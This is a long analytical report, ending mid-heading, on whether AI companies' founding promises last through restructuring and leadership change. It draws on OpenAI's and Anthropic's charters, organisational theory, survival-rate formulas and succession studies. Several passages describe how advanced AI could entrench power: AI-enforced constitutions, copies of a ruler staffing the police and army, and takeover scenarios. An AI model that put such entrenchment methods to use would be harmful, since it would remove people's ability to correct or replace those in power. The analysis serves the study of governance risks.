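# Do AI developers' founding commitments survive restructuring and changes of leadership?

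## The founding promises and what it means for them to last

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems began with a promise to put something ahead of profit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Anthropic, which makes Claude, started in 2021 with seven co-founders and a public purpose in its legal charter. The founders of DeepMind, a London laboratory, set conditions on its sale to Google in 2014. All three have since taken on new investors or a new owner, and OpenAI has changed its legal structure twice.

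Suppose that in 2026 an adviser persuades an AI company's leaders that nobody, including its own management, should ever have sole command of its most powerful system. The leaders sincerely agree and publish a promise. In 2032 the company has to make an irreversible decision about who will command that system. By then the chief executive may have left, outside shareholders may own most of the company, and someone may have edited the web page with the promise on it. Will the promise still affect the decision? Anthropic has begun to plan for part of this problem. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it set out rules for who would govern the company once most of its co-founders had gone.

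### Lock-in and the value of lasting influence

Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time and are hard to reverse. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), uses a more exact definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterward. A state can meet this definition even if escape is possible, and MacAskill treats rulers who could change course but never will as a central case.

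People's influence is often expected to fade because they die, their successors disagree with them, and rivals or new inventions upset their plans. Forethought's essay argues that advanced AI could remove each of these causes of change. A dominant government or company could train an AI system to enforce a written constitution, give it authority over the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. It could also periodically reload the original copy to check that later versions still interpret the constitution the same way. Permanence could also be reached in stages. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use the time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty, a process that MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". His possible example is the United States Constitution. The framers' values have lasted in modified form for about two and a half centuries,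 and could last far longer if the US builds the first superintelligent systems and bases AI-run institutions on those values. Both conditions are big assumptions, and the example is a famous survivor among many constitutions that failed.

These arguments are about possible technology and have little data behind them. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed lock-in among the weak points of that argument and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

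If lock-in is a real prospect, though, anyone who hopes to affect the long-run future through an AI company needs their influence to last until the irreversible decisions are made. How long a promise is likely to last depends on the hazard rate, the chance per year that a company drops a promise it has kept so far or leaves it with no real force. At a constant 10% a year, a promise has about a 73% chance of lasting three years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. At 3% a year, the ten-year figure is about 74%. These rates are only illustrative, and a real hazard is unlikely to be constant, since a takeover or a stock market listing can concentrate years of risk in a few months. The same promise could therefore be worth far more to someone who expects the decisive moment in 2029 than to someone who expects it in 2045.

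Some people doubt that AI leaders' promises matter much. *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this depends on whether the first team to build human-level AI then escapes ordinary competition. The team's good intentions are crucial if it does, but otherwise markets and regulation will keep shaping how AI systems behave, and the virtues of a particular chief executive will matter relatively less. This is a fair point about where to spend effort, but the companies' legal structure is still worth influencing because it is one of the institutions through which market pressure acts.

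### The promises as first written

OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). Its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a financial return. The founders said they chose a nonprofit because researchers who were free of financial obligations could concentrate better on doing good. They wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, it would be important to have a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, and a group of donors that included both committed $1 billion.

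Some promises in that announcement were much firmer than others. OpenAI was legally a nonprofit from the start, but its promise of openness was closer to an intention. It said it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish and would share its patents, "if any", with the world.

OpenAI's current copy of its founding announcement lacks a word that appeared in the original. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the text the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. In that version, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording from OpenAI's website a day later. The copy OpenAI now hosts is still dated 11 December 2015, but it reads "as possible" and omits "safely". The change is small, but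 it is a reason to take founding texts from copies made at the time.

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a one-page set of principles for its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter said that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". In it, OpenAI promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".

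The Charter's most unusual promise, which few companies have ever made, is to give up a race to a rival. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. But OpenAI kept the right to judge every important term, including which rivals share its values and how close they are to AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

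Anthropic's founding promise is shorter and is in its certificates of incorporation, which Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state of Delaware and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted. In the earliest, from 2021, the company promises to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 instead says "for the long term benefit of humanity". The same purpose appears, with a hyphen added, in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the 318-page prospectus, which also warns that Anthropic cannot assure investors that it will achieve that purpose.

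Anthropic's second founding commitment was about control of the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's first investment documents in 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would one day elect directors. This became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company who are to choose a majority of its board.

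OpenAI began with fairly specific promises about its own conduct, most of which no outsider could enforce, while Anthropic wrote a very general purpose into a legal instrument. It is easier to catch a company breaking a specific promise than a general one.

### What the law adds

A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn money, but it must spend it on its stated purpose and may not pay profits to the people who control it. In the United States, a state attorney general can take a charity to court if it strays from its purpose. Nonprofits also file a public document with the tax authority every year, as Willison notes, which is why there is a yearly official record of OpenAI's mission statement. Anthropic is a company and has no such obligation, so no equivalent record exists for it.

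A fiduciary duty is the legal obligation of someone who manages another's affairs to act loyally and carefully in that other's interest. Directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its stockholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis said, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. When OpenAI declared a fiduciary duty to humanity, it applied this legal term to a beneficiary that cannot sue. The phrase was less far-fetched for a nonprofit than for an ordinary firm, because a nonprofit's directors do owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose.

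A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which places it between a nonprofit and an ordinary company. Anthropic says in its registration statement that Delaware law requires the company to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in its certificate. In Gadinis's example, a PBC's directors would have had grounds to turn Musk down.

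They would have had no obligation to do so. The law requires directors to weigh the three interests but lets them decide how much weight to give each. Anthropic acknowledged this when it introduced the Trust. It said that PBC status permits directors to balance the public interest against returns but does not make them accountable to the public, and that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic created the Trust to try to fill this gap with a stockholder that has no interest in the share price. There is also little experience with PBCs as large as OpenAI or Anthropic. The listed PBCs that Boston 25 News mentions, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller.

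The main events up to Anthropic's filing ran as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind, whose founders set conditions on the sale |
| December 2015 | OpenAI announces itself as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges |
| 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter |
| 2019 | OpenAI adopts a "capped-profit" structure, with a ceiling on investors' returns |
| 2021 | Seven co-founders start Anthropic |
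| 2023 | Anthropic sets up the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman as chief executive; he returns within a week |
| 2024 | OpenAI cuts the mission statement in its tax filing for the year to one sentence |
| October 2025 | OpenAI replaces the capped interests with ordinary shares in a PBC |
| April 2026 | OpenAI publishes new principles that give AGI less prominence |
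| October 2026 | Anthropic files to sell shares to the public |

### Four forms of a commitment

A company's commitment can exist as a person who holds it, a published text, a legal right of control, or a habit of conduct. Each of these can fail in a different way, so a company can lose a commitment in one form and keep it in another.

A person can apply a promise to situations that nobody foresaw when it was made, but the company loses that person's judgment when they leave. The person need not be a founder. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that the researchers who build frontier systems have unusual power over their employers, because they are few and training more takes years. It also argues that they often care about different things than their leaders do. If a few hundred of these researchers share a commitment, it could survive a change of chief executive.

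A written promise stays the same when staff change, and outsiders can check a company's conduct against it, but whoever runs the website can rewrite it. A legal right of control, such as the power to appoint directors, binds even leaders who have stopped believing in the promise, but only if its holder is willing to use it. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Artificial Intelligence* predicts that such controls will fail at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that both companies limited shareholders' influence but left their missions open to pressure from "superstakeholders", other parties to whom they gave a large stake in future profits. A habit of conduct, such as testing every system for dangerous abilities before release, is closest to actual decisions, but it can lapse without anyone announcing it.

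OpenAI's founding commitment survived in one form but not in another. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI deleted nearly all of its mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, leaving a single sentence that did not mention safety. This was one of six changes counted in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). Over the same period, the nonprofit kept its legal power to appoint the company's board, and it retained that power as the OpenAI Foundation after the restructuring of October 2025. Whether the founding commitment seems to have survived therefore depends on whether one looks at the mission statement or the power of appointment.

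OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which promises to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it instead, was still on the company's website in June 2026. OpenAI had also published a new set of principles that April. According to a comparison by Euronews (2026), these kept the aim of benefiting all of humanity but treated AGI as only one part of a wider rollout of AI.

### A test of persistence

An adviser in 2026 cares about what a developer will decide in 2032, and the four forms of commitment matter only so far as they affect that decision. A commitment therefore persists if it leads the developer to a different decision than incentives alone would have. Incentives are all the pressures that a developer without the commitment would also face, including revenue, competition, the threat of lawsuits and the need to recruit.

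A founding commitment to public benefit is tested only when it conflicts with commercial success. Anthropic maintains that the two do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions. If that is right, years of good behaviour in those decisions are weak evidence of what the company will do when they do conflict. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a cost to shareholders in the near term. The warning makes it harder for investors to complain later, but it does not show that Anthropic has given up an opportunity.

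The test is hard to apply for other reasons too. Keeping a promise can benefit a company by attracting customers or scarce researchers, so an apparent sacrifice may be long-term self-interest. A conditional promise, such as OpenAI's commitment to assist a rival, cannot be tested until the condition is met, and OpenAI judges whether it has been. Nor can anyone observe how the same company would have acted without the promise. The best evidence therefore comes from cases in which the sacrifice was visible at the time and competitors with similar incentives chose differently.

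A promise that passes the test was not necessarily wise. A company may abandon an early commitment because it has learned something, and that commitment would fail the test just as if the company had given in to investors. Anthropic faced this problem when it designed the Trust, which it called an experiment. It wanted a structure that nobody could easily undo while the stakes were high, but it doubted that it had got the design right on the first attempt. It therefore allowed large supermajorities of stockholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and made the required majorities rise as the Trust's power grew.

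## Theories of why an organisation's early values last or fade

Anthropic designed its Trust in the belief that some early choices would need changing. Sociologists who study organisations have more often tried to explain why early choices are so hard to change. Their theories describe how founders' values can outlast the founders, while theories about money and competition describe how those values fade. A laboratory that builds the most capable AI systems faces both sets of forces at once.

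### How founding traits persist

Biologists call it imprinting when a newly hatched gosling follows the first moving thing it sees and keeps following it. The idea entered the study of organisations in 1965, according to *Imprinting* in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management. That year, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organisations take on traits that suit the society around them, because founders can only build with the resources available at the time. *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), the version of the argument in his selected papers, starts from the fact that forms of organisation have a history.

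Stinchcombe argued that an old organisational form might last because it is still the best way to do the job, because people with a stake in it defend it, or because the organisation has no better competitor. A laboratory's habit of publishing its research could survive because it still attracts good scientists. Its nonprofit board could survive because the directors defend it and the staff think it makes the laboratory respectable. Either could also survive if the laboratory had no serious rivals, but AI is now a competitive field.

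Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting more precisely in 2013. In their account, an organisation goes through a short period in which it is unusually open to influence, picks up traits that reflect its surroundings, and keeps those traits after the surroundings have changed. A laboratory that remains a nonprofit while donations cover its costs is therefore no evidence of imprinting, because the conditions that produced the nonprofit are still there. Marquis and Tilcsik also argued that sensitive periods can recur, for instance in a crisis, so that later imprints are layered over earlier ones.

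OpenAI fits imprinting theory fairly well. In 2015 it had pledges from donors and wanted researchers used to academic freedom, and a nonprofit that encouraged publication suited both. Its need for capital in 2019 opened a second sensitive period, in which it took on investors and their expectations. The influence of both periods is still visible in its structure, in which a nonprofit appoints the board of a company with ordinary shares. But the theory fits a little too easily, because it can count any trait that lasts as an imprint and attribute any change to another sensitive period. Statistical tests on ordinary firms can partly address this problem, but the theory alone cannot predict which period's influence will prevail at OpenAI when the two conflict.

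In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed a more mechanical explanation, the attraction-selection-attrition cycle. People apply to organisations whose goals resemble their own. Managers, who joined in the same way, hire applicants who seem to fit, and people who turn out not to fit leave. Over the years the staff become more alike, and the founder's goals shape what they have in common because the founder chose the first managers.

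In a small laboratory with a cautious founder, the cycle of hiring and attrition could preserve the founder's values well. Researchers who worry about safety apply, interview later applicants and make colleagues who dismiss the worry feel unwelcome. Once the laboratory needs thousands of people, however, many will apply for the pay or prestige, and recently hired managers will choose among them. Attrition can also work against the founder. If a new chief executive puts revenue first, those who joined for the mission are the most likely to resign, and each resignation leaves a staff more comfortable with the change. The cycle therefore preserves the values of whoever is in charge, and a change of leader can change which values those are.

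Evidence for the attraction step is weak. *Do People Make the Place?* examined people who had job offers from the same two organisations and had to choose between them. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but in none of the other needs measured. People who choose an AI laboratory with a prominent mission may differ more from those who choose another employer.

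### What money and competition do

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). The theory holds that whoever supplies something an organisation badly needs gains control over that organisation. The supplier's power grows with the importance of the resource, the supplier's freedom to withhold it, and the difficulty of finding it elsewhere.

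Suppose a laboratory needs $1 billion for its first large system, $10 billion for the second and $100 billion for the third. Donors who share the founders' aims might provide the first sum. For the second, the laboratory turns to large companies and investment funds that want a return, and the founders write protections for the mission into the deal. By the third, its staff, buildings and supply contracts all depend on the money arriving on time. An investor who dislikes a founding promise can then undermine it without a vote, simply by hesitating over the next round, because leaders who need the money will look for ways around the promise themselves.

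Ownership also shifts. If founders start with the whole company and their share shrinks by 15% in each of eight funding rounds, they end up with about 27%. Special voting shares can preserve their voting majority, but the company still needs investors for a ninth round. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter's prediction about "superstakeholders" rests on similar reasoning.

Pfeffer and Salancik expected managers to resist control by those who supply their organisation's resources, for example by using many suppliers. A laboratory with ten eager investors doesn't depend on any one of them. Revenue can also free a company from relying on investors, but it then depends on its customers, and a very large customer, such as a government, may make its own demands.

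Competition can make a commitment less effective even if nobody at the laboratory abandons it. Suppose two laboratories start at the same size. One doubles every year, while the other uses some of its resources to keep its promises and grows by 90% a year. The second laboratory is about 74% as large as its rival after six years and about 29% as large after 24. It still keeps its commitment, but by then another company may be making the decisions that matter. This could happen much faster in AI if investors and customers favour the best system, since a laboratory that falls slightly behind could then miss an entire funding round.

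This argument assumes that keeping promises costs a laboratory more than it brings in, and that rivals avoid the cost. A law that requires the same safety tests of every laboratory would remove much of this disadvantage. An investment boom can temporarily do the same, because investors with more money than they can easily place will also fund laboratories that keep their promises.

### The longtermist account

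Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the very distant future. Its proponents have had to think hard about whether effects last, because an effect that fades within a century matters little to them.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill assessed long-run changes by their significance, persistence and contingency. For a rule that nobody may have sole command of a powerful AI system, significance is how much better the world is while the rule holds, and persistence is how long it holds. Contingency is the extent to which the rule would not have come about anyway. He multiplies the three, so a rule that scores near zero on any of them has little value. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, he adds that the effect must also be predictable. If nobody can tell whether a lasting change will do good or harm, its persistence is no reason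 to bring it about.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney considers attempts to move the world into a better state that then stays in place. Their value depends on how much better the state is, how much anyone can raise its probability, how long it lasts, and how long the worse state would have lasted otherwise. The last factor is easy to overlook. If an adviser persuades a company to adopt a safety rule in 2026, and a new law would have imposed the same rule in 2028, the adviser has made a difference for two years, even if the rule stays in force for a century.

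Tarsney also points out that persistence by itself is easy to achieve. Someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years, but it will have made no important difference. A company's promise to benefit humanity could last in much the same way if it is so general that the company never has to change a decision to keep it.

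His main concern is that people may not understand societies well enough to find rules under which good institutions might last a long time. Such rules would have to withstand a temporarily powerful bad leader and still adapt to new circumstances. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of expert predictions in his research declined toward chance five years out. Tarsney suspects that this reading is too pessimistic, because the experts in Tetlock's data stayed significantly above chance. Five years is also about how far ahead an adviser in 2026 would be looking when considering a decision in 2032.

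Tarsney's model compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health work in poor countries, which he assumes will produce 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is research to prevent a catastrophe that would end civilisation, which raises the chance that civilisation exists in a thousand years by a minute amount, p. After that, random events can cancel the difference. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or, if civilisation had died out, another intelligent species could have evolved and replaced it. Where v(t) is the value of civilisation at time t, and r is the yearly rate of cancelling events, the expected value of the research is

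p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

The term e^(−rt) is the chance that no cancelling event has happened by time t, and it reduces the value of later years as a discount rate would. In one version of the model, people settle space, so v(t) eventually grows with the cube of time while e^(−rt) shrinks. In that version, according to Tarsney's published paper, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the research is the better use of the money only if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one cancelling event in roughly 7,400 years. For comparison, the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity an even chance of surviving the century, which implies a constant risk of about 0.0069 a year, about fifty times higher.

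If a company's promise has a hazard rate of 10% a year, that is more than 700 times Tarsney's break-even rate. Such a promise could affect the distant future only if it lasted until an event that made its effects permanent.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could cause values to become locked in. They claimed that it would make it feasible to preserve detailed values exactly, and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions of years or longer. Under global lock-in, all powerful actors end up with values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. If this argument is right, a promise made in 2026 needs to last only until lock-in, and even a fairly high chance each year that it will be abandoned is tolerable if lock-in is close.

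### The survival formula

The simplest way to estimate whether a promise will last until the deadline is the formula

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

where h is the yearly hazard rate, t is the number of years, and S(t) is the chance that the promise is still in force. The table applies it to decisive dates 2, 6 and 24 years after 2026.

| Yearly hazard | Decision in 2028 | Decision in 2032 | Decision in 2050 |
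|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.001 |

AI systems could plausibly fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers all three scenarios but leaves open how likely each one is. MacAskill's essay for Forethought cited a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 from the forecasting site Metaculus, which leaves a 23% chance that it comes later or never.

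The date of a decision can affect a promise's chance of surviving until then as much as the annual hazard does. For a decision in 2032, raising the hazard from 3% to 25% cuts that chance by a factor of almost five. At a hazard of 10%, moving the decision from 2028 to 2050 cuts it by a factor of ten. A promise with a 3% hazard that must last 24 years is about as likely to survive as one with a 25% hazard that must last two and a half years.

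Nobody knows the date of the decision. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, says that in theory people should weight the impact of their actions at each possible date by how likely that date is. If the three dates in the table are equally likely and the hazard is 10%, the promise has a 47% chance of surviving until the decision. More than half of that chance comes from the 2028 case, and only about 6% of it comes from the 2050 case. Putting the average wait of nearly eleven years into the formula would give roughly a third, which is too low.

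Whether people working through corporate promises should plan for early automation depends partly on how quickly those promises fail. Forethought estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more when automation comes around 2035 than when it comes by 2027, mainly because the early scenario carries a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. Work against takeover in the early scenario therefore has to reduce the risk by 30–50% more to be equally valuable. If a promise has a 10% chance of failing each year, it is about 2.3 times as likely to survive until the end of 2027 as until the end of 2035, which more than makes up the difference. If the chance is 3%, it is only about 1.3 times as likely, and work in the two scenarios is nearly equal in value.

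A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that work aimed at early dates is more useful at later ones than the reverse. That seems right for promises, because a rule in place by 2028 may still be there in 2032, while one planned for 2032 would come too late to help in 2028.

For a surviving promise to matter, the company also has to remain important. Forethought thinks one of today's leading laboratories would very likely build the decisive system in the 2027 scenario. By 2035 other companies or a government project could plausibly have overtaken today's leaders, and by 2045 the United States and China are about equally likely to be ahead. If a company has a 60% chance of still leading in 2032 and its promise has a 53% chance of surviving, there is a 32% chance of both.

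### Where a constant hazard misleads

The formula uses the same risk of failure for every year, but that risk may fall as a commitment ages. Stinchcombe observed that new organisations fail more often than old ones, partly because people have to learn unfamiliar roles and rely on strangers. A new commitment may be fragile for similar reasons.

The measured hazard can also fall without any promise becoming safer. Suppose half of all promises are sturdy, with an annual hazard of 3%, and half are flimsy, with a hazard of 25%. The average hazard starts at 14%. After six years companies have dropped most of the flimsy promises, and the average hazard among those that remain is about 7%. A promise picked at random from the original mix has a 24% chance of lasting 24 years, while a constant hazard of 14% would give it less than 3%. A promise's age is therefore evidence about which kind it is, and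 someone unsure of the hazard should not just put their average guess into the formula. Similarly, in Tarsney's model, allowing for uncertainty about the key quantities strengthens the case for longtermism, but the case then relies on small probabilities of enormous payoffs.

Suppose instead that a promise has a 2% chance of being abandoned in a quiet year and a 30% chance in a year with a restructuring or a stock market listing. Its chance of lasting six years is then 89% if all six are quiet, but only 45% if two of them include such an event. An adviser in this position would learn more from the company's financing plans than from the number of years remaining.

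The worst case for the adviser is a hazard that rises with the stakes, because the promise is then most likely to fail when it is needed. If the hazard is 10% a year for five years and 50% in the year of the decision, the promise has about a 30% chance of surviving, compared with 53% in the table. The pressure could also ease at that point if the company were so far ahead that its leaders no longer worried about rivals, though they might then be more tempted to take sole command.

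The formula ignores the possibility that a company drops a promise and later readopts it. Suppose a company without the promise has a 5% chance each year of adopting it, and a company with the promise has a 10% chance each year of dropping it. If an adviser secures the promise in 2026, it has a 58% chance of being in force six years later, compared with 21% without the adviser. The adviser therefore raises the chance by about 38 percentage points, less than the 53 that the simple formula gives. This is why Tarsney counts recoveries as well as catastrophes among the events that cancel an early intervention.

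### Advanced AI as a keeper of values

Advanced AI might eventually bring the hazard of values fading close to zero. Besides the AI-enforced constitution, MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes ways people could preserve their values. If Stalin had been able to train an AI that closely imitated him, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might design the preferences of the AI systems that succeed them, or alter their own minds so that they could never change a cherished belief. Two countries could also sign a treaty that lasts indefinitely, if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it.

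MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" depends on the risk of losing power shrinking at each stage. If the leaders of a world government have a 10% chance of losing power in their first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, 2.5% in the next forty, and so on, their chance of never losing it is about 81%. If the annual risk stayed constant, however low, that chance would be zero.

A company's founder could try to use the same technology to protect a founding promise, by training the company's AI systems on the promise and giving them a part in enforcing it. This would work only if someone who still holds to the promise is in control when the technology arrives. If a successor drops the promise in 2031 and the technology arrives in 2032, it will preserve the successor's values. The prospect of lock-in therefore makes it more valuable for a promise to survive until the technology arrives, but doesn't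 make this more likely. MacAskill similarly expects the values of those who first gain power during the transition to AGI to matter most.

Even before AI systems become more advanced, they might give a company's promises some protection. If a company trains its models to follow published principles, it would have to retrain them to abandon those principles, and employees or customers may notice. But the protection still depends on who has the authority to order the retraining.

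Technology that lets people design their successors would preserve bad values as readily as good ones, and MacAskill fears that people will use it to entrench the moral errors of their own time. He is more interested in the survival of values than of particular people, and he includes values that contain a method for their own revision. A founder who took this seriously would try to preserve a way of correcting mistakes as well as a list of promises, but the founder or a successor who agreed would still have to be in control when a correction was needed.

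## Statistical studies of founders, conversions and foundation ownership outside AI

AI developers are too few and too young for a reliable estimate of the rate at which founding promises fail. Researchers have measured similar outcomes in other industries, at Silicon Valley start-ups that changed their chief executive, nonprofit hospitals and insurers that became for-profit, and Danish companies that foundations control. These studies tracked plans and services that a new leader or owner had the power to change, though none tracked a promise like OpenAI's.

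### Founders' plans at Silicon Valley start-ups

In the mid-1990s the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies began interviewing founders and chief executives of young technology firms. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) uses data on 100 of these firms to examine how founders' ideas about employment shaped later personnel management. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) uses answers from both founders and chief executives at 156 firms and tracks the firms until June 2001.

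The interviewers asked a founder to describe the model of the organisation he or she started with, and the current chief executive to describe his or hers. They coded the answers by what tied employees to the firm, how the firm selected them and how it coordinated their work. Five combinations were common enough to name. For example, a "commitment" firm hired people who fitted its culture and relied on their sense of belonging, while an "engineering" firm hired for skills and offered interesting work.

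At 94 firms, or 60%, the founder and the chief executive described the same type. That figure overstates how often clear plans lasted, because at 48 of those firms neither person's answers matched any of the five models. Among the 86 firms whose founder described one of the five, the chief executive described the same one at 46 (53%). The firms were at most ten years old, so a constant hazard rate would have to be at least 6% a year to produce this much change.

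Of the 60 firms that had brought in a chief executive from outside, 42 (70%) had changed the founder's plan, compared with 34% of the other 96 firms. The researchers' counts also include changes at firms without a clear model. The outsiders may not have caused the difference, since a board that already wants a different kind of company has a reason to look outside.

These answers describe intentions, which founders may misremember. But in an earlier analysis of the same project, the founder's original plan predicted a separate measure of how much administration each firm had, while the current chief executive's plan did not. Founders' early ideas were therefore still visible in how the firms worked, which is stronger evidence of persistence than a chief executive repeating them.

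Hannan and colleagues estimated that changing the plan tripled a firm's hazard of failure, after allowing for industry, revenue and other differences. Appointing an outsider without changing the plan had no appreciable effect on that hazard, although only 18 firms did this, too few for a precise estimate. Neither kind of change significantly affected a firm's chance of listing on the stock market. Among 42 firms that listed, the market value of those that had changed only the plan grew more slowly, by about 5% a month. Compounded over three years, that difference would leave a firm that kept its plan worth almost six times as much as one that didn't. An effect that large is hard to accept as a general rule when it comes from 42 firms during the dot-com boom and crash.

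Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found in *Labor Pains* that changing a start-up's employment model increased staff turnover, mostly among the most senior employees, and that this turnover hurt the firm's performance. The threat of such resignations could give an AI developer's leaders a selfish reason to keep a promise. But the start-ups' employment models concerned employees' own working lives, and staff may mind less, or not even notice, when a company weakens a promise to the public.

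### Changes of chief executive

Founders are often replaced as chief executive because their company is doing well. Noam Wasserman studied successions at 202 internet firms and found that the rate of founder replacement rose sharply when the firm finished developing its product and each time it raised money from outside investors. He called this a paradox of success. Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018) found support for the effect of funding rounds across several industries. They also found that founders were more likely to stay when the top management team had more specialised technical knowledge.

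According to *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs*, companies backed by venture capital appear to replace founders at markedly higher rates than companies without strong outside investors, often because the investors believe a new leader is best for the business. Haveman and Khaire (2004) noted that a company's strategy often changes after its founders leave, partly because their successors tend to come from outside the company.

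It is harder to tell whether the new leader causes the change. In a 2003 study, Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed managers who had worked at more than one company and found that differences between individual managers explained a significant part of companies' investment, financial and organisational policies. A manager who borrowed heavily at one company, for example, would tend to do so at the next. But if a board that wants to expand hires a chief executive known for expanding, the policy may come from the board.

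*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) addressed this problem with a large panel of listed American companies. It separated departures unrelated to the company's policies, such as deaths, from those that the board or the company's situation brought about. Policies changed no more than usual after the unrelated departures, but the changes after the others were abnormally large, especially when the company probably had a wider choice of successors. The paper also concluded that managers do not carry a personal style from one employer to the next, and that the standard statistical test for such styles is unsuitable.

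Whether a founding commitment survives may therefore depend more on why the founder left than on the departure itself. A board replacing a founder who has died may look for someone who will continue the same policies, but a board that dismisses a founder to change direction will look for someone who wants the new direction, which puts any promise that stands in the way at much greater risk. However, Fee and colleagues measured the ordinary policies of established companies, and a young AI developer may depend far more on one person's judgment.

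Some founders try to prevent their own removal with dual-class shares, which give them more votes per share than public investors get. EIN Presswire's *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* describes a study of 79 venture-backed American companies that listed with such shares between 2002 and 2020. The researchers matched each with a similar company that had one class of shares. Chief executives at the dual-class companies had about three times the voting power on average and stayed for a median of 6.6 years after the listing, compared with 4.3 years at the others.

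Most of that gap arose because other companies bought the single-class firms more often. The researchers found no significant difference in internal replacements, in which the board removes the chief executive or the chief executive resigns. But across both groups, chief executives with less than 5% of the votes had a 21.4% chance of leaving in a given year, compared with 9.2% for those with more. Above 10%, additional votes made little difference. Chief executives whose companies had the worst shareholder returns were about twice as likely to be replaced as those whose companies had the best.

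At the 9.2% annual rate, the person who leads a company at its listing in 2026 would have about a 56% chance of still leading it six years later. Sunset provisions, which end the special voting rights after a fixed time, made little difference to how long chief executives stayed, but few had taken effect by the time of the study. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate effect of voting power.

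Extra votes may still help to preserve a founding commitment, even if they do little to keep the founder on as chief executive. Companies with dual-class shares were sold less often, and a new parent company can discard promises more easily than a new chief executive can. Founders with high-vote shares were also more likely to keep a senior post after stepping down as chief executive, and a few returned to the role.

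### Nonprofits that became for-profit

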